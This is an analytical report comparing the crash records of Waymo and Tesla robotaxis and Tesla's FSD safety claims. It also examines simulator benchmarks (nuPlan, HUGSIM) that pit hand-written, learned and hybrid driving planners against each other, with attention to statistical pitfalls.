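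Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury to account for the 32% that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for the other categories, so the comparison probably understates its advantage there.

The size of the reduction varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts for human drivers. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 predicted, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 predicted, or 48% fewer. These make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

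Other drivers probably caused most of those 88 by running into the Waymo, since the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end anyone. The airbag figures fit this explanation. Waymo's own airbags deployed in about one in six of its airbag crashes, compared with two in three for human drivers, and being hit from behind seldom sets off a car's front airbags. Crashes of this kind also make it harder to compare planners. If half of a fleet's crashes would have happened whichever planner it used, a new planner that prevents half of the rest lowers the total by only a quarter.

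The method comes from a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The page's running totals are not peer-reviewed, but anyone can recalculate them from the files Waymo publishes.

### Failures that leave no crash

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data on human drivers work the same way. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not enter the comparison. The figures in the table also leave out failures that involve no crash, such as blocking first responders, even though these could lead to a death. Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a news report from April in which officials said that five Waymos had blocked first responders during a shooting.

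Recalls also reveal faults that crash rates can miss. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over faulty software, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. By the time a company finds such a fault, it may have caused only a few minor crashes, too few to noticeably change a crash rate averaged over many millions of miles.

In October 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is three links to video footage and includes no crashes, so the allegation is unproven. If it is true, the robotaxis have been putting children at risk in a way that their crash count doesn't yet reflect.

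### Tesla's robotaxi crashes by month

Tesla started its Austin service with a safety monitor in each car, an employee who could stop the car. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The table combines the crash reports in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* with later counts from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter openly critical of Tesla.

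| Month | Crashes with a monitor aboard | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 | – |
| September 2025 | 4 | – |
| October to December 2025 | 1 a month | – |
| January 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| May to July 2026 | – | 3 a month |
| August 2026 | – | 9 |
| September 2026 | – | 6 |
| Month not given | 2 | – |
| Total | 19 | 24 |

Crash records for recent months may be incomplete. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

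For almost a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to redact every crash narrative as confidential business information. It released all 17 in May 2026, and most of them made the company look better. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) labels each crash by cause. It attributes eight to another party, including one in which a city bus's bicycle rack scraped a robotaxi waiting at a red light. It labels seven as contacts by the automated system, including one in which a robotaxi's mirror clipped a trailer hitch and another in which a robotaxi's rear end hit an electrical pole at 1 mph.

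Tesla writes these narratives, and they don't always match the coded fields beside them. According to the narrative in a June 2026 report, the robotaxi came to a stop before an SUV reversed into it, but the coded field lists the robotaxi as backing up, as Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out.

A remote employee was driving in the other two of the 17 crashes. One car drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade. By September 2026 there had been five such crashes. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field. An analyst who relies on the coded data would therefore blame the planner for a person's mistake. But excluding these crashes would hide the planner's other failures, because in at least four of them the car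 had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over.

Crash reports only cover collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky remote driving is. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of its remote drives ended safely. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car. It also has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which it said it had never used outside training.

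### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

Early in 2026, several outlets calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed far more often than human drivers. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes then on file and got one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. Gioino put this at "four times" or "eight times" the human rate, depending on the benchmark, and EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) gave a third figure.

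| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate that includes unreported bumps, one per 200,000 miles | 5.0 | 3.5 times |
| Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 4.0 times |
| Police-reported crashed vehicles in the US, 2022 | 3.3 | 5.3 times |
| Police-reported crashes, one per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 8.75 times |

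The largest multiple contains two mistakes. The figure of 2.0 is close to the national rate for crashes, but a fleet's record should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles, which lowers the multiple to 5.3. The human figure still includes only crashes reported to the police, while Tesla's includes a tyre that touched a kerb at 2 mph and a pedicab that clipped the mirror of a stopped robotaxi.

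Counting only the crashes that injured someone avoids most of this problem. Two of the 14 did, both in July 2025. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or 2.6 over 800,000 miles. So Tesla's robotaxis had about as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had, but two crashes are compatible with anything from a tenth of the human rate to nearly three times it. The benchmark also reflects the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, and a remote employee was driving in one of the two crashes.

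On the other hand, the safety monitors must have prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have done worse than the record suggests. Tesla hasn't published how many crashes they prevented. The mileage is also uncertain. Gioino puts the fleet at about 700,000 paid miles by November 2025, but Electrek had earlier calculated one crash every 55,000 miles from the nine crashes up to then, which implies about 500,000 miles. If the true total was 600,000 instead of 800,000, every multiple in the table rises by a third.

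The 14 crashes therefore don't show that Tesla's cars were four or eight times as dangerous as human drivers, or that the cars were safe enough to run without monitors.

### Tesla's driverless miles

The driverless record is short but more informative, because nobody in the car could prevent a crash. In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The fleet had already had at least six driverless crashes by then, so "notable" must exclude minor ones. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile at the start of September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

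Based on these mileages, the driverless cars had 18 crashes in roughly the first million miles and 6 in roughly the second. This suggests that their crash rate fell, whereas Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles. If the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Late reports could still close much of the gap.

Over the whole period, Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or 12 per million miles, with a 95% range from 7.7 to 17.9. Jang's estimate for Waymo, which also includes minor crashes and mostly falls under the same reporting rules, is 5.59 per million miles across four cities. In Austin, where much of Tesla's fleet drives, the estimate for Waymo is 10.15, or about 5.7 if a more plausible mileage figure is used. Tesla's driverless cars therefore seem to have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's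 overall, but the difference in Austin could be small.

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-generated news brief, Tesla reported 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October with no injuries and no airbag deployments, and said human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four with airbag deployments over the same distance. A federal report seems to contradict the claim of no injuries. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph in September, and a rider later alleged having sought medical care.

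Including that rider makes little difference to the comparison with human drivers. If nine injury crashes were expected, chance would produce one or none only about once in 800 tries. The bigger doubt is whether all 3.1 million miles were driverless, since the report covers California, where Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the same doubt applies to the 10 million "autonomous" miles Tesla announced in December. Even if all 3.1 million miles were driverless and nobody was injured, the true rate could be as high as 0.97 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so nobody can yet say whether Tesla's cars injure people more or less often than Waymo's.

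Headlines about Cybercab crashes also need careful reading, because the total includes both driverless service and test runs. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel. Four of them happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened during higher-speed test runs with a driver in the car.

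### Counting cars instead of miles

Crashes per car can be a misleading measure for smaller fleets. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) lists 68 crash reports from Waymo, 8 from Avride, 2 from Zoox and 2 from Tesla for June 2026 or shortly after. The Tesla count omits the June crash with the reversing SUV, which Tesla had filed as a more urgent five-day report. The article puts the fleets at 3,871 cars for Waymo, 196 for Tesla's driverless service and 36 for Zoox.

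Waymo had 1.8 crashes per 100 cars, Tesla 1.5 and Zoox 5.6, but these rates don't account for how far the cars drove. By late July, Tesla's driverless fleet had covered fewer than 2,000 miles per car in total, while the average Waymo drives about 4,300 miles a month, so Tesla's lower rate doesn't show that its cars are safer. Zoox's rate is based on two crashes and could be too high or too low.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

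Tesla has far more data on FSD in customers' cars. An earlier edition of its safety report gave one major collision per 2.9 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 505,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. These figures would make driving with FSD nearly six times as safe, and Tesla has since claimed nine times.

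Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected to Tesla's method in June 2026, drawing on a Reuters investigation. Their main complaint is that Tesla counts airbag crashes for its own cars but crashes in which a vehicle was towed for everyone else, and many tow-away crashes are milder. Tesla says tow-away crashes are the closest match among the federal data sets it considered, since most police-reported crashes involve only property damage. The senators reply that federal data include a separate category for airbags.

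Waymo's benchmarks give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers' own airbags deploy in 1.06 crashes per million miles, or one per 940,000 miles. Against that rate, FSD's advantage shrinks from nearly six times to about three times. The true advantage is probably smaller still, because Waymo's benchmark covers busy city streets, while more than half of FSD's miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer.

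The senators also object that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Tesla addresses this well by comparing FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves. This removes differences between cars and in how they transmit data, but not differences in where and when people use FSD. For example, if an owner switches FSD off in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving.

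Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before impact. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla counts the crash under manual driving. This lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual driving rate it is compared with. Under the federal 30-second window, the crash would count under FSD.

A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and Tesla acknowledges that lost connections and damage can affect its data. This should matter less when comparing Teslas with other Teslas, but it makes FSD look safer than it is when compared with the national average, which is based on data from investigators and police.

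Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the narratives for customers' cars are still redacted, even though Tesla has released those for its robotaxis. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, were still questioning how much the public could learn from the redacted records. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance features in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These counts can't be converted into crash rates without the matching mileage. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles in under a year, which would raise the average crash rate even if the software hadn't changed.

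All these figures describe a human and a planner together. A federal investigation into this division of labour, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), examined whether FSD, in some 2.4 million cars, failed to detect when it couldn't see properly and to warn the driver.

### Is Waymo safer because of its planner?

Suppose that Waymo's cars do turn out to crash less often than Tesla's. The planner would be one of several possible reasons.

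| Difference | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Hybrid, with a large learned part | End-to-end model |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Much less reliance on such maps |
| Remote help | Staff advise the car | Staff sometimes drive it |
| Main locations | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Austin, Dallas, Houston |
| Driverless experience | 271 million miles by June 2026 | About 2 million by September 2026 |

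Two Tesla crashes show how hard it is to separate these causes. In September 2025 a robotaxi turned into a car park in Austin and hit a metal chain across the entrance. In May 2026 another did the same in Dallas. The cameras may have missed a thin chain that another sensor would have detected, which would be a failure of perception. A detailed map might have marked the entrance as closed. Or the model may have registered the chain and driven on because its training data contained few examples of chains. The reports don't show which explanation is correct, and only the last one concerns planning.

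The effect of experience is just as hard to separate from the effect of the planner's design. Waymo has had far longer than Tesla to find and fix faults, which would help its record whether its planner was learned or hand-written. Comparing each company's first 2 million driverless miles would be fairer in that respect, although Tesla started years later, with better computers and training methods.

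Austin offers the best chance of a matched comparison because Waymo and Tesla both drive there. Tesla's fleet covered more miles in the city than Waymo's for one week in October 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). If one company had 10 reportable crashes per million miles and the other had 5, each would need to drive about 5 million miles for the difference to be detectable. Injury crashes are rarer, with Waymo's rate in Austin at 0.52 per million miles, so detecting a twofold difference would take about 45 million miles each. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June.

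Small samples have already produced misleading rankings. After Tesla's first 250,000 miles, Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. Tesla's figure came from only four crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 24,000 miles to one per 230,000. Even a well-matched comparison from Austin would measure whole driving systems. It could help passengers choose a taxi, but engineers couldn't use it to decide which planner to build.

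### When one company changes its planner

When a company replaces a hand-written planner with a learned one but keeps the same cars, sensors and roads, comparing its safety record before and after is much closer to a controlled experiment. Motional made that change, but Hu's account of it gives no crash or disengagement rates from before or after. Its figures are about engineering. For example, training the planner on its own simulated driving raised the computing needed more than tenfold, and Motional then cut it by a factor of more than eight. Hu argues that the new planner will cope better with unfamiliar places, but a before-and-after comparison is still needed to test that.

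Tesla's change in 2024 happened on a far larger scale, in customers' cars that ran both versions. An analyst would compare the updated cars in the weeks before and after the update, on the same types of road, and count every airbag crash, whether FSD or the driver was in control at impact. Detecting a 25% improvement would take about 385 crashes in total. There are now 950 airbag crashes in nine months involving Tesla's driver-assistance features, so a change of that size today would produce enough data within a year. Outsiders would need the mileage for each software version.

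A change in safety after an update might not be due to the new planner's driving. Drivers may watch more closely for a few weeks after an update, or trust a smoother planner too much. Tesla's end-to-end model also changed how the car interprets its camera images, so an improvement might come from better perception. The best test would give the new planner to a random half of the cars and keep the old one in the rest, which would at least balance the weather, roads and drivers between the two groups.

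A falling crash rate is much weaker evidence. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.71 per million miles up to the end of 2025, and its later totals imply about 0.61 for the first half of 2026. This drop can't reliably be credited to newer software with more learned parts, because two periods with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time, and the mix of cities also changed.

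## Testing both kinds of planner on the same scenarios

A simulator can start two planners from the same instant, behind the same parked van, and let each drive on in its own way. This matches conditions more closely than giving a new planner to a random half of a fleet, which would balance the roads and the weather only on average. Simulator tests have undermined the assumption that learned planners drive better than hand-written ones, though the latest learned planners have caught up. Combinations of the two usually score highest. But the ranking depends on the simulated traffic and the scoring, so it is hard to apply to real roads.

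### What the simulator holds constant

Most of these tests use nuPlan, a public simulator built from 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. Every planner receives the same detailed map, the same route and the positions of all the objects in the recording, so perception errors have almost no effect on the results. Each planner returns a path for the next eight seconds, and the same controller drives the same simulated car along it.

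In replayed traffic, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, even if that means driving into the car under test. In reactive traffic, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration based on its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists never react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the simulator, says their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

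Using the same scenarios also helps distinguish real differences from chance. Suppose planner A causes 25 collisions in about 1,100 scenarios and planner B causes 16. If A crashes in all 16 scenarios where B does, then A alone crashes in nine scenarios and B alone in none. Two equally good planners would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But if they share only five crashes, A alone crashes in 20 scenarios and B alone in 11, and equally good planners would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A report on such a test should therefore give the number of shared failures as well as the totals.

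Researchers mostly use three sets of scenarios. Val14 has 1,118 ordinary scenarios of 14 types. Test14-hard has 280 scenarios that an earlier planner handled badly. The third, interPlan, has 80 scenarios that researchers edited to add problems such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers.

### How a nuPlan score is built

Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100, and a planner's result is the average. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the formula:

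scenario score = 100 × (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other parts)

| Part | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Multiplier | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, ½ for hitting an object such as a cone |
| Leaving the drivable area | Multiplier | 0 |
| Driving against traffic | Multiplier | ½ beyond 2 metres, 0 beyond 6 metres |
| Too little progress | Multiplier | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance |
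| Time-to-collision | Weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 seconds, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Share of the human driver's distance |
| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the length and severity of speeding |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the human driver in the recording went round a parked van. A planner does the same, drives 3 metres against traffic, covers 80% of the human's distance and is otherwise perfect. Its weighted average is (5 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 0.94, and the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane halves it, so the planner scores 47 out of 100. A planner scores 0 if it waits behind the van for the full 15 seconds or drives into it.

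This is a serious drawback for a safety comparison, because a cautious planner and a dangerous one can get the same score. Planners with the same number of crashes can also get different scores. In Le Large and colleagues' tests on the ordinary set, two planners each had 25 at-fault collisions but scored 92.2 and 93.0. Anyone who wants to know which planner is safer needs the collision counts.

The definition of fault matters too. A planner is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or has a side collision at an intersection or while straddling lanes. Being hit from behind doesn't count, so a planner that brakes abruptly may lose points for comfort and progress, but not for being rear-ended.

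### PDM-Closed and the 2023 challenge

The best-known hand-written planner on nuPlan is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built by extending the IDM. It works as follows:

1. A graph search finds the lanes that lead along the route and takes their centre line as the path.
2. The planner forecasts that every nearby road user will keep its present speed and direction.
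3. It drafts 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
4. It simulates four seconds of driving for each proposal, using the same kind of controller and car model as nuPlan.
5. It scores each simulated drive for collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic, progress, time-to-collision and comfort.
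6. It picks the best proposal, but brakes hard instead if it expects that one to end in a collision within two seconds.

The speed in each proposal comes from the IDM formula:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = 1 + 1.5v + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

In this formula, v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, Δv the speed at which that gap is closing and s* the planner's target gap. Dauner and colleagues set a to 1.5, b to 3 and δ to 10. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres behind a stationary van, with a target speed of 13 metres per second, s* is 39.6 metres and the acceleration is −0.08 metres per second squared, so the car has just begun to slow down.

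PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. If a van blocks half the lane, shifting a metre to the side probably won't clear it, so the car will stop and wait. In Le Large and colleagues' tests, PDM-Closed got a score of 9 on ten interPlan scenarios that required overtaking a parked vehicle and a score of 74 on ten where a small swerve was enough.

Even so, PDM-Closed beat the learned planners of its time. It scored 92 on the ordinary set in reactive traffic, while the best of three established learned planners scored 72. The plain IDM, by then more than twenty years old, scored 77. Most of the improvement over the IDM came from generating, simulating and scoring alternatives. PDM-Closed's score fell to 86 without the forecasts and to 88 without the range of speeds.

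A version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It was officially a hybrid, but its learned part adjusted the path only beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those two seconds, so the hand-written part did all the driving. The learned part was there because a third of the contest score measured how closely the plan matched the recorded human drive. When Dauner and colleagues later let the learned part adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

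The contest also exposed a weakness in open-loop testing, a common method that compares a planner's plan with what the human driver did next, without letting the planner steer. A simple network that used only the centre line and the car's own recent motion scored 86 on the open-loop test but 54 in closed-loop simulation, where it drove the car. PDM-Closed scored 42 on the open-loop test and 92 in closed-loop simulation. Small errors have little effect on the open-loop score because the test returns the car to its recorded path at every step, but they add up in closed-loop simulation.

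PDM-Closed had an advantage that it wouldn't have on the road. It chooses among its proposals using a scoring function that closely resembles the one the nuPlan simulator uses to score its driving.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table shows more recent scores in reactive traffic, rounded to whole numbers. They come from several papers, including *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) and *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025).

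| Planner | Kind | Ordinary set | Hard set | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 75 | 41 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Hand-written | 90 | 79 | – |
| RAD | Mostly hand-written | – | 81 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 83 | 69 | 25 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85 | – | 37 |
| LAD | Learned by imitation, with a language model | – | 71 | 40 |
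| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 91 | 85 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by reinforcement | 94 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Hybrid | 93 | 82 | – |
| FlowDrive with refinement | Hybrid | 93 | – | 44 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94 | – | 54 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | – | – | 74 |

How a learned planner was trained seems to matter more than the fact that it is learned. Planners that only copy human drivers still trail PDM-Closed on the ordinary and hard sets, while those that learned by trial and error in simulation match or beat it. *CaRL* (2025) reports training its planner on 500 million samples in nuPlan itself. GIGAFLOW learned by driving among copies of itself and was never trained on nuPlan's recordings. Unlike planners that only copy human drivers, both could learn from the consequences of their own mistakes.

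Adding hand-written code to a learned planner also helps a great deal. *FlowDrive* (2025) presents two versions of its planner, one purely learned and one that also refines and selects its paths. In reactive traffic on the ordinary set, the purely learned version scores 85 and the other about 93.

Differences of a point or two mean little. CaRL scored 90.6 on the ordinary set in its developers' tests and 93 in Hagedorn and colleagues', a larger gap than the ones between most of the top planners. The score also isn't an absolute measure of good driving. A replay of the human driver's own path scores only 80 on the ordinary set in reactive traffic, because the simulated cars no longer behave like the real ones the driver was responding to.

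The name "hard set" is misleading because the set contains scenarios that are hard for one particular planner, PDM-Closed. Researchers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest. This gives an advantage to any planner with different weaknesses, so a learned planner that beats PDM-Closed on this set may still do worse than PDM-Closed on a set chosen another way.

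RAD shows how much of the difficulty comes from features that PDM-Closed lacks. Ghosh and colleagues built RAD by extending PDM-Closed to search for a new route at every step, consider neighbouring lanes and relax its rules on lane direction when something blocks the way. The score rose from 75 to 81 on the hard set and from about 42 to 72 on interPlan, far above every purely learned planner in the table. The right hand-written rules could therefore handle many situations that had seemed to require learning. RAD isn't entirely hand-written, though, because it also considers typical manoeuvres taken from recordings of human drivers.

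### Does learned traffic favour learned planners?

IDM traffic is unrealistically passive. The cars keep to the centre of their lane and respond only to what is directly ahead, so they ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane. A planner could score well by exploiting that. Several groups have therefore replaced IDM with neural networks trained on real traffic, and their results seem to contradict each other.

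Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that learned traffic helped learned planners. On the hard set, the score of the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while that of the learned Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. PDM-Closed kept its lead on a random set, 90.6 to 88.5. They conclude that rule-based planners had been taking advantage of the simple traffic.

Hagedorn and colleagues used a different traffic network, called SMART, and got a different result.

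| Hard set | IDM traffic, nuPlan-R tests | nuPlan-R traffic | IDM traffic, SMART tests | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 67 | 76 | 74 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 76 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | – | – | 85 | 82 |
| Replay of the human driver | 69 | 86 | 69 | 64 |

With SMART traffic, PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner grew slightly, to 11 points. The human driver's scores in the last row may explain why the two studies disagree. Compared with IDM traffic, the driver's recorded path scores 17 points higher in nuPlan-R's traffic but 5 points lower in SMART's. In nuPlan-R, the network controls only the few vehicles that interact most with the car under test, and all the others replay the recording. The recorded path fits that traffic well because most of the vehicles still move as they did around the human driver.

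nuPlan's older replay mode gives almost the same scores as nuPlan-R. With all traffic replayed, Look lists 65.1 for PDM-Closed on the hard set and 76.0 for Diffusion Planner, against 67.3 and 75.7 in nuPlan-R. Much of the reversal probably comes from following the recording, which favours a planner trained to do what the recorded driver did. It doesn't show that realistic traffic favours learning.

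Parts of the score have the same bias. For example, progress is measured against the distance the human driver covered. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that rules tied to the recording penalise planners that don't imitate the human driver, even if they drive well, and that this partly explains the shifts in both studies. As traffic reacts more, the recorded path becomes harder to follow and a worse standard for comparison.

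Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that rule-based planners lose more points than imitation-based ones when SMART traffic replaces IDM traffic on the hard set, 4.5 on average compared with 2.8. But they tested only two purely rule-based planners. The plain IDM planner lost 7 points, while PDM-Closed lost 2, less than the average imitation-based planner.

They base their warning about dense traffic on lane-change scenarios from interPlan with few, some and many surrounding cars, all driven by SMART. As traffic got denser, PDM-Closed's score fell steadily from 62 to 54 to 46. CaRL's fell from 69 to 49 to 29, and a network called PlanCNN went from 56 to 12 to 0. Rule-based planners tended to give up on the lane change, while learned ones failed more suddenly. The individual scores are rough because there were only ten scenarios at each density, so one failure can move a score by ten points.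 Still, someone deciding when to trust a planner can manage a gradual decline more easily than a sudden collapse.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this question in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained a planner by self-play, in which every car in the simulation runs the same network, and compared it with PDM-Closed in eight kinds of traffic, using two sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. The traffic included the IDM, SMART, replayed recordings and several self-play networks, some set to drive aggressively or cautiously.

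On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed won with four kinds of traffic: the IDM, SMART, replay and the basic self-play network. The learned planner won with the other four, which were versions of a self-play network with adjustable driving styles. So only some kinds of learned traffic favoured the learned planner.

On the other set, which the researchers chose for its many interactions, the learned planner scored higher with all eight. In IDM traffic it scored 45 and PDM-Closed scored 24. But the selection gave double weight to scenarios that require a turn or a lane change to reach the goal, and a planner that doesn't reach its goal scores zero. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its scores on this set partly reflect that missing feature. A planner like RAD might do much better.

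Distelzweig and colleagues also built a simple hybrid that switches from PDM-Closed to the learned planner when all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero. The hybrid came first in 15 of the 16 comparisons. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of planner in a similar way, and its learned planner can take over when the hand-written one gets stuck behind an obstacle.

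### Sixteen textbook planners on one model's perception

All of these planners received almost exact positions for everything around them. Look's November 2026 experiment instead gave hand-written planners the imperfect perception of an end-to-end model.

Look tested UniAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives in three dimensions and renders what the car's cameras would see. HUGSIM also inserts cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the car under test. UniAD used the images to detect objects, make forecasts and outline the road. Look kept those steps unchanged and replaced only the last one, the planner. UniAD's own planner and sixteen textbook planners each drove the same 436 scenarios. The textbook planners had no detailed map, and Look did not tune them for HUGSIM.

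A planner's HUGSIM score is the share of the route it completes multiplied by an average of its marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time-to-collision and driving comfortably. UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the other seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 by combining a search for paths that a car can physically follow with an optimizer that adjusts the path and speed. Picking the best of sixteen slightly exaggerates its lead over UniAD's planner, but that lead was seven times its standard error, and another planner with the same optimizer scored 41.0.

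| Inserted car | Gain (± one standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the tested car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

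The gains were largest for two hazards that textbook planners handle explicitly, stationary cars and oncoming cars. The path search finds a way around stationary cars, and the planner checks its path against the forecast positions of oncoming cars. That check doesn't help when the forecast is wrong, as it was for cars that steered at the vehicle.

The textbook planner's slower driving can't explain most of its improvement. It reached 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner. Look grouped the scenarios by the difference in speed and found that the textbook planner gained 14.6 points where the two drove at nearly the same speed, but only 4.0 where it was much slower. Slowness sometimes hurt, because UniAD's faster planner had already passed when a car swerved towards it.

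UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, or 17%, the best textbook planner finished the route using the same perception model, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In the 131 runs where both planners hit a car, the cause is unclear, and some of those crashes may have been unavoidable. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished. So 17% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the learned planner's share of the blame. Running the planners on the true positions of the cars would help separate the causes, but Look did not do this.

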